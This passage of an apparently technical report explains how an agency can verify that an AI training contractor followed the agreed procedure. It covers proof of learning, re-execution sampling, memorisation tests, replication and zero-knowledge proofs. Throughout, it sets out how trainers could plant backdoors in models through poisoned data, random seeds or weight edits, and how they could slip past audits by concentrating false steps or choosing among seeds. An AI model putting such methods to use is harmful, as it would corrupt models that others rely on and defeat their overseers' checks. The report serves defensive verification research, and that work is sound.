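Suppose the contractor writes 250 documents that plant a backdoor. If it includes them in the declared million and trains exactly as agreed, it has poisoned the dataset but followed the procedure. If it leaves them out of the declaration and secretly trains on them, it has departed from the procedure by data addition.

The delivered weights could be identical whether the trainer declared the poisoned data or added it secretly, so no test of the finished model can distinguish the two cases. Repeating the run would expose a secret addition, but it would not reveal poison in the declared data. Once somebody notices the backdoor, the agency could find declared poison by searching the committed dataset, though this search would miss any hidden documents.

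Cryptographic proofs have the same limit. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, which proves that a trainer carried out the training steps correctly on committed data. The paper lists data poisoning as one of ZkAudit's two major limitations.

Whether an action counts as a departure can depend on how the agreement defines $D$ and $A$. Suppose the contractor switches off a filter that would have removed the 250 documents. This is a departure if $D$ is the raw collection and filtering is part of $A$. But if $D$ is the collection after filtering, the contractor has only declared a bad dataset, and repeating $A$ would not reveal the problem. The agency therefore has good reason to include data preparation in the procedure.

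Shumailov and colleagues planted a backdoor using only clean pictures by departing from the training procedure, so even a perfect screen of the dataset would miss it. If the agency approves training code without noticing that it plants a backdoor, a contractor who runs that code has followed the procedure, even if it was dishonest to propose the code.

### Backdoors planted through random numbers

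*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows why the source of randomness has to be part of the procedure. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount.

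They first prove that a trainer can add such a backdoor to any classifier if the customer can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The proof requires that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), which is about the weakest assumption in cryptography. The backdoored model checks each input for a hidden digital signature, and nobody without the key can efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original. But the signature checker is added to the model, so someone who inspects the weights might find it, and repeating the declared training run would not produce it.

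Their stronger result concerns a customer who sees everything, including the weights and the training data. It covers random Fourier features, a method that uses a network with one hidden layer. The trainer draws the hidden layer's weights at random, leaves them fixed and trains only the output layer. A dishonest trainer follows this method on the prescribed data, except that it draws the hidden weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. No efficient (polynomial-time) test can distinguish the resulting model from an honest one, even if the trainer also reveals the random numbers it used.

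This proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a related result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. That proof assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables, is hard to solve.

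For these models, repeating the run with the declared random numbers would reproduce the backdoor. Statistical scans of the weights would not detect it either, unless they could solve the underlying mathematical problem. However, developers of modern networks usually train every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights would survive that training.

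There is also some doubt about what the attacker gains, because anyone can cause mistakes in many models by slightly altering certain inputs. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key to the Fourier-feature backdoor can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples of this kind than the key provides.

### What the 2026 results add for deep networks

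Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa extend the idea to networks with many layers, under three conditions. The first layer must be a random matrix $A_1$ that stays fixed during training and compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$ numbers, where $m < n$. The remaining layers, taken together as a function $g$, must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

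The dishonest trainer generates the first layer together with a secret vector $z$ for which $A_1 z$ is almost zero. For any input $x$,

$$g(A_1(x+z)) = g(A_1x + A_1z) \approx g(A_1x)$$

so the model gives nearly the same output for two clearly different inputs. A system that compares pictures might then treat two different pictures as a match. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find pairs whose outputs are anywhere near as close, and the trainer's advantage grows roughly like $2^{n/m}$. Everything except the randomness of the first layer is the same as in honest training.

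Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability than Goldwasser and colleagues did. The honest and backdoored models follow almost the same probability distribution, so even a test with unlimited computing power can beat guessing by only about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the size of the input and $m$ is the size of the first layer's output. The guarantee is good when the first layer compresses the input a lot. Their demonstration on small pictures of clothing reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers, which makes $\sqrt{m/n}$ about 0.57, so the theorem offers little assurance that this backdoor is hidden. A simple classifier applied to the network's output was right about 89% of the time, so the network did learn something useful.

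Language models don't normally begin with a frozen random layer that compresses their input, so the theorem doesn't cover the contractor's model.

In two other results, an attacker edits the weights after ordinary training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) proves that distinguishing its edited model from a clean model with random noise added to the weights is as hard as a version of sparse PCA. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that training doesn't naturally produce such noisy weights. Their own method strengthens a direction that the network already uses to tell two classes apart. It worked on two standard kinds of image network, and none of the five defences they tried removed the backdoor without ruining the model. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the backdoor is undetectable in practice.

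Both results are less worrying for a verifier who has a training record. Eggen and colleagues assume that the customer has no clean model to compare with, but an agency that can repeat the declared run can make one. The contractor would also have to explain the noise in the other method, unless it had persuaded the agency to accept "add random noise" as the last step of the procedure.

### Three ways to control the randomness

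Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies for backdoors planted through random numbers, each combined with a proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm:

- the verifier supplies the randomness;
- the trainer proves that it sampled the randomness properly;
- several parties, at least one of them honest, draw it jointly.

If the agency supplies the random numbers, it should wait until the contractor has committed to the dataset. Otherwise the contractor would know the order of the data in advance and could write documents to suit it. This arrangement protects the agency from the contractor, but other users of the model would have to trust the agency, which could plant its own backdoor by choosing the starting weights.

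A joint draw avoids this problem. The contractor commits to a random number $a$, the agency announces a random number $b$, and the contractor then reveals $a$. Both use $a \oplus b$, which combines the two numbers bit by bit. The result is random if either party chose its number at random. The contractor could refuse to reveal $a$ after seeing a result it dislikes, so the agency should count a refusal as a failure.

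The parties can also use a public source of randomness that neither controls. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) computes the seed from the latest block of a blockchain, which nobody can predict before it appears. ZkAudit uses public random bits with a timestamp, or derives the order of the data from the root of its Merkle tree.

Goldwasser and colleagues warn that proving correct execution takes the trainer considerably more work than training alone. They also think their remedies mainly suit customers who need computing power and can specify the algorithm themselves. The agency probably hired its contractor for expertise as well as computing power, so the contractor may have designed the procedure it would have to prove it followed.

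### A seed computed from the dataset

Choi and colleagues let the trainer produce its own seed, but make the seed depend on every record. For a dataset with records $d_1, \dots, d_a$,

$$s = H\big(H(d_1), \dots, H(d_a), s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

where $H$ is a cryptographic hash function and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses. Two public generators then turn $s$ into the starting weights and the order of the data. A verifier who has the record hashes and $s_{\text{rand}}$ can recompute the seed and check both.

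Changing one bit of one document changes its hash and therefore $s$, which gives the whole dataset an unrelated order. This makes it difficult to invent a false history for a finished model. Suppose the contractor has trained on the pirated archive and wants to declare a clean dataset instead. The clean dataset has its own prescribed order, but the saved checkpoints show signs of training on other records at other times. The contractor also can't design a document to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when training reaches that document.

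The starting weights are harder to reason about. A dishonest trainer might look for a seed from which training on the false dataset ends at the weights the trainer already has. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this would take an impractical number of attempts. Reordering the units in a hidden layer doesn't change what the network computes, and a layer with $b$ units has $b!$ orderings, which is more than 3.6 million for just ten units. Training from a random start could end near any of these equivalent versions, so it is very unlikely to end near a particular one.

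The argument assumes that the equivalent versions lie far apart, which Choi and colleagues have not proved. It fails for simple linear models, where training reaches the same weights from almost any starting point.

The seed requires the full dataset in advance, so it can't be used for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its data as it trains. It can be used when data arrives in large instalments, because each instalment can have its own seed. The seed also doesn't prevent data addition, since the trainer can follow the prescribed order and insert batches from a second dataset.

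### How much the trainer can gain by choosing among seeds

Choi and colleagues include $s_{\text{rand}}$ so that trainers can repeat an experiment with different seeds. Its 32 bits allow 4,294,967,296 values, and the trainer may declare whichever it likes best. If a share $q$ of seeds has some property the trainer wants, the chance of finding it among $N$ seeds is

$$1 - (1-q)^N$$

Trying all the values would find a one-in-a-billion property about 99% of the time, but a one-in-a-trillion property only about 0.4% of the time.

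This is far from enough to plant the backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues describe, because every row of the first layer has to nearly cancel the secret vector. Even if one row did so by chance once in a thousand draws, all 256 rows in their demonstration would do so together only once in $1000^{256}$ draws. Forcing the trainer to generate its starting weights from such a seed therefore blocks the attack, unless the trainer also designed the generator.

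Choosing a favourable data order is more realistic, because the trainer can inspect the order without training anything. Suppose 20% of the agency's documents concern disability benefits, and the contractor wants more of them at the end of the run. The last 1,000 documents would normally include about 200 of them, give or take 13, but the best available order would include about 280.

That could matter, because *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) found that data order was the main reason fairness varied between otherwise identical runs. The data in the most recent updates strongly affected the model's accuracy for particular groups. Nobody has shown that a shift from 20% to 28% would noticeably change the agency's model, and a large language model may respond differently from the classifiers in that study.

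Selecting a seed for the finished model's behaviour takes far more computation, since each seed needs its own training run. If acceptance test scores follow a bell curve across seeds, the best of 100 runs will on average score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winning run's training record would be flawless and contain no trace of the other 99. The agency could learn of them only from evidence outside the record, such as the contractor's computing bills.

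Shrinking $s_{\text{rand}}$ would give the contractor fewer seeds to choose from, but even ten bits would allow 1,024 experiments. The contractor can also get as many new seeds as it wants by making small edits to the documents, such as adding a space, before it commits to the dataset. Deriving the order from a Merkle root has the same weakness. It would be better for the contractor to commit to the documents first and for the agency to then supply a number that replaces $s_{\text{rand}}$. The contractor could still claim that a run had crashed and ask for a new number, so the agency should require it to restart with the old one.

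## Checking a training record by partial re-execution

If the agency and the contractor draw the random numbers jointly after the contractor has committed to its documents, the contract prescribes one particular run, and the agency must check whether the contractor carried it out. Repeating the whole run would settle this, but Choi and colleagues point out that a government that did so routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. A more practical approach is to repeat a small part of the run and compare the result with the training record.

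### Keeping checkpoints and repeating segments

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues described the basic method, called proof of learning, in 2021. The trainer saves checkpoints during training and records which batches it used between them. The verifier later picks a few segments, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the training on the recorded batches, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end. A segment passes if the two are close enough.

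"Close enough" needs a scale, because some segments move the weights much further than others. Choi and colleagues use a later version of the check, which divides the gap by the distance that the segment covered:

$$e_i = \frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert_2}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert_2 + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert_2\right)}$$

Here $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the recorded checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, $\hat{W}_i$ is the set of weights the verifier got by repeating the segment, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is straight-line distance over all the weights. If a segment moved the weights by 20 units and the repeat lands 0.1 units from the recorded checkpoint, the error is 0.5%. A stricter threshold for $e_i$ rejects more dishonest trainers but also more honest ones.

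The verifier can choose which segments to repeat by plotting how far the weights moved between checkpoints and how the loss on held-out data changed, then picking the segments that stand out.

### Why two honest runs differ

Computers store the numbers in a neural network with limited precision and round the result of each calculation. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format can't hold all the digits of 100,000,001. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. If the computer does the subtraction first and then adds 1, it gets 1.

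The order of additions therefore affects the answer. A graphics processor adds up thousands of numbers in parallel, and different kinds of processor combine them in different orders. Two processors can compute slightly different gradients from the same weights and batch. The next step starts from slightly different weights, and the differences can build up.

Using the same hardware can avoid the problem. Liu and Sharma repeated the beginning of a small run on the same hardware and got exactly the same bits. But the agency may not own the kind of processor the contractor used. *OVIG* measures the differences across ten kinds of processor, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. Honest gradients usually differed most at the start of training. A tolerance based on the early steps therefore rarely rejects an honest trainer, but it is looser than necessary for the rest of the run.

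In 2024 Srivastava and colleagues proposed removing the noise instead of tolerating it. As *OVIG* describes the approach, the trainer records how it rounded its calculations. Two processors whose results differ slightly may round to different values, but a verifier who copies the trainer's recorded choice can make the two calculations match again. If this works throughout the computation, the verifier can compare hashes without allowing any tolerance.

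The drawback is that the log is large, because the trainer has to record rounding decisions throughout the model even when training only a small part of it. In *OVIG*'s own comparison, this approach had 4.75 times as much verification overhead as *OVIG* and needed about 1,150 times as much storage.

### What a tolerance lets through

Researchers have published several ways to forge records that pass the 2021 check. Longer segments accumulate more noise and so need a larger tolerance, which gives a dishonest trainer more room to cheat.

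*OVIG* reports an experiment that shows how much the length matters. The simulated attacker knew the verifier's rule and pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as the rule allowed. The rule was a limit on the distance between weights, as in proof of learning. The table gives the share of target answers that the attacker managed to change:

| Steps between checkpoints | BERT (classifies text) | Qwen3-4B (language model) | ResNet-152 (classifies images) |
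|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

The experiment targeted questions on which the model favored the right answer by only a small margin, which made the answers easy to change. Changing an answer with a large margin would take a stronger intervention.

*OVIG*'s own check compares gradients instead, because common training operations, such as capping large gradients, can shrink the trace that a departure leaves in the weights. The verifier repeats a segment, then computes two gradients on the same batch, one at its own final weights and one at the weights the provider recorded. It sorts the differences by size and compares the whole distribution with limits set at three times those measured in honest runs. It uses the whole distribution because a single total distance can hide a large change that affects only a few weights.

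With this check, the same attacker changed none of the target answers, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints. The check also caught every instance of four cruder departures, including dropping a tenth of each batch and computing at lower precision than promised. It rejected fewer than 0.5% of steps in honest runs. When its limits came from a different dataset or setup, it rejected at most 1.1% of honest segments.

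These are good results, but they come from experiments rather than a proof. In the main language-model tests, the provider trained only 25 million of the model's 4 billion weights. The limits might not hold for a very different model or training method. The check also doesn't cover attacks on the optimiser's stored state.

### Looking for signs of memorisation

Repeating segments takes a lot of computing, so a quicker test that covers every segment would help the agency decide which ones to repeat. Choi and colleagues developed such a test in 2023, in the paper that named the problem "proof of training data". It relies on the fact that a model's loss on a record is unusually low just after training on it. They define the memorisation of a record $d$ by weights $W$ as

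$$M(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}\big[L(d', W)\big] - L(d, W)$$

where $L$ is the loss and $D_v$ is a set of held-out records. If the average loss on the held-out records is 3.30 and the loss on $d$ is 3.25, the memorisation is 0.05. Some records are much easier to predict than others, so the verifier averages over a sample from each segment. The prescribed data order also determines which records to hold out, which keeps the trainer from choosing a convenient set.

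They tested this on the GPT-2 run described earlier, which had 18 segments of 1,000 steps. Average memorisation of each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment and then faded. Unlike an invented checkpoint, a genuine series of checkpoints therefore shows roughly when the model saw each part of the data. The pattern was clearer in larger models, at least up to 1 billion weights, but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

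To detect skipped data, the verifier looks at how much the memorisation of each record rose during the segment:

$$\Delta_M(d, i) = M(d, W_i) - M(d, W_{i-1})$$

It computes this rise for the held-out records and finds the level below which the lowest tenth of them fall. Few records that the model really trained on will fall below that level. Records that the trainer skipped behave like held-out ones, so about a tenth of them will. If a share $F$ of the declared segment falls below the level, the skipped share $\kappa$ satisfies

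$$\kappa \le \frac{F}{0.1}$$

up to sampling error. For example, if 3% of the segment's records fall below the level, the trainer skipped at most 30% of the segment.

Choi and colleagues simulated trainers who left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment. With only 1% of the data, the estimate consistently distinguished even small omissions from honest training. The estimate is only an upper limit on how much was left out, so a high value doesn't prove that the trainer skipped anything. The verifier would repeat the training for that segment to find out.

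The memorisation test also exposed both kinds of joined run described earlier. In one experiment, the training record switched from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint. In the other, it included blended checkpoints, chosen so that the validation loss looked normal.

As expected, the test missed added data, even when the trainer added 50% more text to a segment. The distance between checkpoints revealed this addition and a smaller one of 5%, made up of code from GitHub. Repeating the affected segments then gave clearly different weights. But the verifier needs to know how far the weights would normally have moved, and may have to repeat several honest segments to estimate this.

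The new tests add about 1.3% to the computation used in the original run. This is roughly four sets of loss calculations, each on 1% of the data, where calculating the loss on a text takes a third as much computation as training on it. The figure doesn't include repeating any segments.

With that much re-execution, the agency can expect to catch a contractor who skipped much of the dataset or invented part of the run, but still not to detect a pirated novel or 250 planted documents. In *OVIG*'s experiments, the attacker who steered the model towards wrong answers changed 86% of the targets while passing a version of the memorisation test. Passing isn't surprising, since the attacker also trained on all the declared data.

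### How many steps to repeat

A small undeclared addition may be visible only to a verifier who repeats the very step in which it happened. Suppose the verifier repeats each step with probability $p$, chosen independently, and always recognises a false step when it repeats one. If the trainer took $k$ false steps, the chance of catching at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

| False steps | Caught if $p$ is 1% | Caught if $p$ is 5% |
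|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 69 | 50% | 97% |
| 250 | 92% | more than 99.99% |
| 300 | 95% | more than 99.99% |

The length of the run doesn't appear in the formula. Three hundred false steps are 1.7% of an 18,000-step run and 0.03% of a million-step run, but a verifier that repeats 1% of the steps is equally likely to catch them in either. That means repeating 180 steps of the shorter run and 10,000 of the longer one.

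If repeating a false step reveals it only half the time, perhaps because the tolerance is loose, the effective value of $p$ is halved. The record would then have to contain about 600 false steps, instead of 300, for the verifier to have a 95% chance of detecting at least one.

A trainer who knows the formula will concentrate the cheating in as few steps as possible. Suppose the contractor plants the 250 documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' study. A verifier who repeats 1% of steps has a 92% chance of catching the contractor if it adds one document to each of 250 steps, but only a 1% chance if it puts all 250 into a single batch.

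A single false step may be enough to plant a backdoor, at least when fine-tuning small models. In *Pots*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) tried to make language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights refuse harmless requests that contained a trigger. The paper describes the experiment as using one-step updates. With a quarter of a batch poisoned, the models refused between 69% and 88% of such requests. But they also refused about 15% to 46% of requests without the trigger, which the agency's acceptance test would probably reveal.

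Sampling single steps works better than sampling long segments when many false steps fall within one segment. If the contractor in the GPT-2 run took 50 false steps, all in one of the 18 segments, a verifier who repeated one segment would have a 1-in-18 chance of choosing that segment. A verifier who instead repeated about 1,000 single steps, scattered over the run, would catch the contractor 94% of the time.

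But to repeat a single step, the verifier needs the exact weights from just before it, so the trainer has to save them at every step. *OVIG* estimates that over a million steps of fine-tuning one part of Qwen3-4B, saving the trained weights at every step would take more than 90 terabytes, while saving them every 2,000 steps would take under 50 gigabytes.

The verifier must also wait until the trainer has committed to the record before choosing which steps to re-execute, and must not let the trainer retry without penalty. With 300 false steps, a dishonest trainer passes about once in twenty attempts. Liu and Sharma therefore register each attempt in advance and treat an abandoned run as a failure.

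### Making up for a low chance of detection

A low chance of detection may still deter a contractor who stands to lose a lot of money. *OVIG* requires the provider to pay a deposit, which it forfeits if it fails the audit. Let $p$ now stand for the chance of catching a dishonest provider, $\eta$ for the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest one, $R$ for the payment for the job, $S$ for the cost saved by cheating and $V$ for any private benefit from a successful cheat. Honesty pays better if the deposit $L$ satisfies

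$$L > \frac{S + (1-p)V}{p - \eta} - R$$

For its example of a million-step fine-tuning job, *OVIG* calculates a deposit of about $2,436 if verifiers check 1% of the segments, and $493 if they check 5%.

These amounts seem reasonable for a provider who only wants to save on electricity, but they could be far too low for one who is paid to plant a backdoor. With a 5% chance of detection and a 0.5% chance of false rejection, every extra dollar of private benefit raises the necessary deposit by about $21. If a backdoor in the agency's model were worth $1 million to a criminal, the contractor would have to deposit about $21 million. The agency also has no reliable way to estimate $V$.

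### Repeating only the last layers

The verifier can check more steps if it repeats only part of each one. In Proof-of-Training-Steps, a method by Seddik and colleagues, the trainer takes one step and reports the new weights. An auditor then repeats the step but updates only the model's last layers.

An auditor can check a training step by recomputing only part of it, because a program computes the gradients for the last layers first. The program runs the batch forward through the whole model, which takes about a third of the work of a training step, and then works backwards from the output. The auditor can stop after the last few layers and compare their gradients with the trainer's. Seddik and colleagues found that this was up to three times faster than recomputing the full step.

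In one test, a trainer declares a clean batch but secretly uses a poisoned one. For most of the models tested, checking the final layer alone revealed the swap when 10% of the batch was poisoned. For Llama-3.2-1B, the difference became clear only at 50%, though checking a few more layers helped. The method also caught trainers who took up to three secret steps before reporting.

The 10% is a share of a single batch. One planted document of average length in Souly and colleagues' study would make up about 0.3% of a batch in the GPT-2 run, far below the smallest share Seddik and colleagues tested. Their method also assumes that the auditor and the trainer have identical hardware, and it is poorly suited to LoRA because LoRA doesn't adjust the layers the auditor checks.

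The auditor can't save effort by checking several steps in a row. The trainer's early layers change with every step while the auditor's stay frozen, so the two models diverge even if the trainer is honest. The agency would therefore have to follow the training as it happens or have the contractor save the weights around each step it might want to check. Checking during training also lets the agency stop a dishonest run early, before it has paid for the rest.

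### A logging program on the trainer's machine

Liu and Sharma's system, Training Witnesses, avoids most of the storage and hardware problems by repeating steps on the trainer's own machine during the run. A program logs data about each step, including fingerprints of the weights before and after it, a hash of the optimiser's state and hashes of the batch. It signs each entry and links it to the previous one, so changing an entry later would break the chain.

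After recording the results of a step, the program computes a pseudo-random number from the log and uses it to decide whether to repeat the step. It repeats 1% of steps on average. The trainer has to commit to each result before finding out whether the program will check it. Afterwards the agency checks the log on an ordinary processor, without repeating any training.

Liu and Sharma ran the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. It increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%. They also swapped, added and removed training sequences. The system detected these changes with near certainty whenever the amount of changed data was large enough, according to earlier research, for effective poisoning. Unlike Choi and colleagues' tests, it reliably detected added data.

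However, they spread the changes evenly over the run. This is the favourable case in the sampling formula because many steps are false. If the contractor put all its undeclared data into one step, the program would have only a 1% chance of repeating that step.

The proved guarantee is much weaker than the measured results for one kind of attack. Storing all the weights at every step would take too much space, so the program multiplies them by a fixed set of random vectors and hashes the result. A trainer who knows the vectors could look for a change to the weights that leaves this result the same. When the program repeats a step, it also compares one randomly chosen weight, so the chance of catching such a change is at least

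$$p \cdot \frac{g}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $g$ is the smallest number that the trainer would have to alter to keep the change hidden. If $g$ were 200 in a model with 2 billion weights, and $p$ were 1%, this would guarantee only a one-in-a-billion chance per false step.

Training on the wrong data would be much harder to hide than the weak bound suggests. With most modern training methods, a wrong batch also changes the optimiser's running averages, and the program compares those in full whenever it repeats a step. The bound therefore matters mainly for someone who edits the weights directly and leaves the averages correct. Liu and Sharma tried to find harmful edits of this kind in a model with 100 million weights, and the fingerprint detected every one that meaningfully changed the model's output.

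The program itself is a more serious concern because it runs on a computer that the contractor controls. Its signing keys and checks are hidden in deliberately obscured code, and the system is secure only if the contractor cannot copy, alter or imitate that code. The program also shares a Python process with the trainer's own software, and Liu and Sharma call their protection against tampering there "best-effort". They tested the system by giving an AI coding agent eight hours to produce a false log that would pass, but did not commission a full security audit. The agent's failure is mildly reassuring, though a skilled attacker with months to work and a valuable contract at stake might succeed.

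Liu and Sharma designed the system mainly to make machine-learning research easier to trust, and they have set up a public leaderboard for certified runs. A researcher seeking a high rank probably has less to gain from breaking the program than a company hiding pirated data from a regulator does.

### Hiring several providers

*OVIG* has a committee of five repeat the chosen segments, and assumes that most members are honest. When the committee checks 5% of the segments, each 2,000 steps long, the whole system adds 14.3% to the run's computation. *OVIG* also assumes that the committee has access to the training data, which would be awkward for an agency training on confidential letters from claimants.

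A customer without computing power of its own could instead hire several competing cloud providers, as *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes. One provider trains the whole model. For some segments of the training run, the customer sends the same starting weights, data and instructions to the other providers and compares all the results.

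The customer can use the honest providers' models to estimate how much honest runs differ, so it doesn't need to know this in advance. The customer measures the distance between every pair of returned models and looks for the tightest cluster, which should consist of the honest providers' models. A statistical test then decides whether the main provider's model belongs to that cluster. Jia and Wyllie's team mostly measure distance by how differently two models respond to partly masked inputs, since a provider can plant a backdoor while barely changing the weights.

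Fifteen experiments tested the method on 16 simulated providers each. In each experiment, half of the providers were dishonest, and each dishonest provider planted its own backdoor. The method misjudged one provider out of 240, classifying an honest provider as dishonest.

The standard test needs about six honest providers, though, and the dishonest ones must not collude. If they all planted the same backdoor, their models might form a tight cluster of their own. The usual distance measure works only for classifiers, so the agency couldn't use it for a model that writes answers. In its comparison, *OVIG* used its own simplified version of the method with seven providers, and the steering attacker changed 64% of its targets without detection.

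Replication can also be expensive. If the customer replicates $m$ segments of $k$ steps with $n$ providers, it pays for

$$m \cdot k \cdot (n-1)$$

extra steps. Training one of the image classifiers took 45 segments of 2,000 steps. Replicating a single segment with 15 other providers would therefore add a third to the cost of the run, but would have only a one-in-45 chance of covering a particular false step. Jia and colleagues argue that a backdoor planted in one step may fade if the provider doesn't reinforce it, and that the provider can't easily save it for the end because it doesn't know which segment will be the last.

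### Checking a record without seeing the data

Most of these checks require the trainer to show someone its data. Choi and colleagues suggest the trainer could hand over only hashes at first and supply the data later on a secure computing cluster. Chang and colleagues settle ownership disputes by examining the checkpoints and training code, without using the training data.

They argue that a real series of checkpoints depends more on the training data than a forged one does, because a forger steers the weights towards a model that already exists. In the terms of information theory, an honest record has more mutual information between the data $D$ and the series of checkpoints $T$:

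$$I(D; T) > I(D'; T')$$

where $D'$ and $T'$ come from a forger who draws data from the same source but manipulates the training algorithm. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is nearly impossible to calculate directly for a series of checkpoints that each contain hundreds of thousands or millions of numbers.

The verifier therefore creates a small set of artificial examples and adjusts them until training on them changes the weights in roughly the way the claimant's record shows. It then trains new models on these examples and tests them on real data. If the record is genuine, the artificial examples should contain useful information about the real data, so the new models should be more accurate than those derived from a false record. The verifier awards ownership to the claimant whose record leads to the most accurate models.

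Chang and colleagues tried this on three kinds of image classifier and two datasets, with one honest record and seven forgeries in each case. With the largest sets of artificial examples, 500 or 1,000 pictures, the honest record always had higher accuracy than the best forgery, by a factor of between 1.07 and 1.41, so some of the margins were narrow. With smaller sets, a forgery sometimes had the highest accuracy.

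The method does not suit the agency because it ranks rival records and sets no standard for a single record. The contractor has no rival, and unlike the forgers in ownership disputes, it did train the model. If it trained on the pirated archive but declared a clean dataset, its checkpoints would still come from real training on real text. Artificial examples recovered from them might be good, and the method never compares those examples with the documents the contractor declared.

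## Cryptographic proofs of training and hardware attestation

With a zero-knowledge proof, the agency could check the contractor's training steps without repeating them or reading the documents. The contractor would have to do a great deal of extra work to produce the proof. But the proof can cover every step, so cheating in a single batch can't go undetected just because the agency sampled other steps.

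### A training step in whole numbers

Most proof systems handle only additions and multiplications of whole numbers, so the contractor must first rewrite training in those terms. Suppose a model has a single weight, $w = 0.50$, and predicts $wx$. For a training example with $x = 2.00$ and the right answer $y = 1.40$, the prediction is 1.00. The loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(wx-y)^2$ has the gradient $(wx-y)x = -0.80$, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the new weight is 0.58.

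In fixed-point arithmetic, the contractor multiplies every number by a scale, here 100, and rounds it. The weight becomes 50, the input 200, the answer 140 and the learning rate 10. Multiplying two such numbers leaves one factor of 100 too many, so the contractor divides each product by 100:

$$\frac{50\cdot 200}{100} = 100,\quad 100-140=-40,\quad \frac{-40\cdot 200}{100}=-80,\quad \frac{10\cdot(-80)}{100}=-8,\quad 50-(-8)=58$$

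The result, 58, stands for 0.58. To prove this step, the contractor proves that it knows numbers that satisfy these equations and match its commitments.

Division needs a trick, because the proof system has no such operation. For their ZkAudit system, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use the fact that $b$ is $a/c$ rounded to the nearest whole number exactly when

$$2a + c = 2c\cdot b + r, \qquad 0 \le r < 2c$$

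for positive numbers. With $a = 1{,}270$ and $c = 100$, this gives $2{,}640 = 200\cdot 13 + 40$, so $b = 13$. Simply cutting off the fraction would turn an update of 0.8 units into zero, and the weight would never move. Rounding properly improved accuracy by up to 11% in their tests.

Each extra binary digit of precision nearly doubled the proving time for one picture, from 47.5 seconds at a scale of $2^{12}$ to 328.3 seconds at $2^{15}$. Verification took about 10 milliseconds in every case.

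The contractor also has to do its real training in this fixed-point arithmetic. If it trained in the usual floating-point format and then proved a fixed-point version of the run, the weights of the two runs would diverge, much as they do between runs on two kinds of graphics processor, and the proof would concern weights that the contractor never delivered.

### Checking a long sum with the sumcheck protocol

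Most of the computation in training a neural network is matrix multiplication, and every entry of a matrix product is a sum of products. The sumcheck protocol lets the agency check such a sum without adding it up.

Suppose the contractor multiplies the row $(1, 2, 3, 4)$ by the column $(5, 3, 4, 2)$ and claims that the result is 31. Label the four positions with two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, so that the first position is 00 and the last is 11. Two short formulas then give the entries:

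$$a(x_1,x_2) = 1 + 2x_1 + x_2, \qquad b(x_1,x_2) = 5 - x_1 - 2x_2$$

All calculations use remainders after division by a prime number, here 101. The protocol takes one round for each bit:

1. The contractor sends $g_1(X) = 11 + 13X - 4X^2$, which should be the sum of $a \cdot b$ over both values of $x_2$, with $X$ in place of $x_1$. The agency checks that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = 11 + 20 = 31$. It then picks a random number, say 3, and computes $g_1(3) = 14$.
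2. The contractor sends $g_2(X) = 14 - 12X - 2X^2$, which should be $a \cdot b$ with $x_1 = 3$ and $X$ in place of $x_2$. The agency checks that $g_2(0) + g_2(1) = 14 + 0 = 14$. It picks another random number, say 5, and computes $g_2(5) = -96$.
3. The contractor opens its commitments at the point $(3, 5)$, which shows that $a = 12$ and $b = -8$. Their product is $-96$, so the agency accepts.

Now suppose the contractor claims 32. It has to send a false first polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 32, such as $11 + 14X - 4X^2$. This differs from the true one by $X$, so the two have the same value only if the agency picks 0. If the agency picks 3, the contractor has to defend 17 when the true value is 14, and it faces the same problem in the next round.

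Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so with $n$ rounds and a prime $p$, a false sum passes with probability at most $2n/p$. This bound is about 4% in the example. Real systems often use primes of about 256 bits, and a sum of 16,384 products takes only 14 rounds, so the bound is far smaller.

The agency doesn't have to run the protocol separately for each entry of a matrix product $C = AB$. It picks random points $u$ and $v$ and checks one equation,

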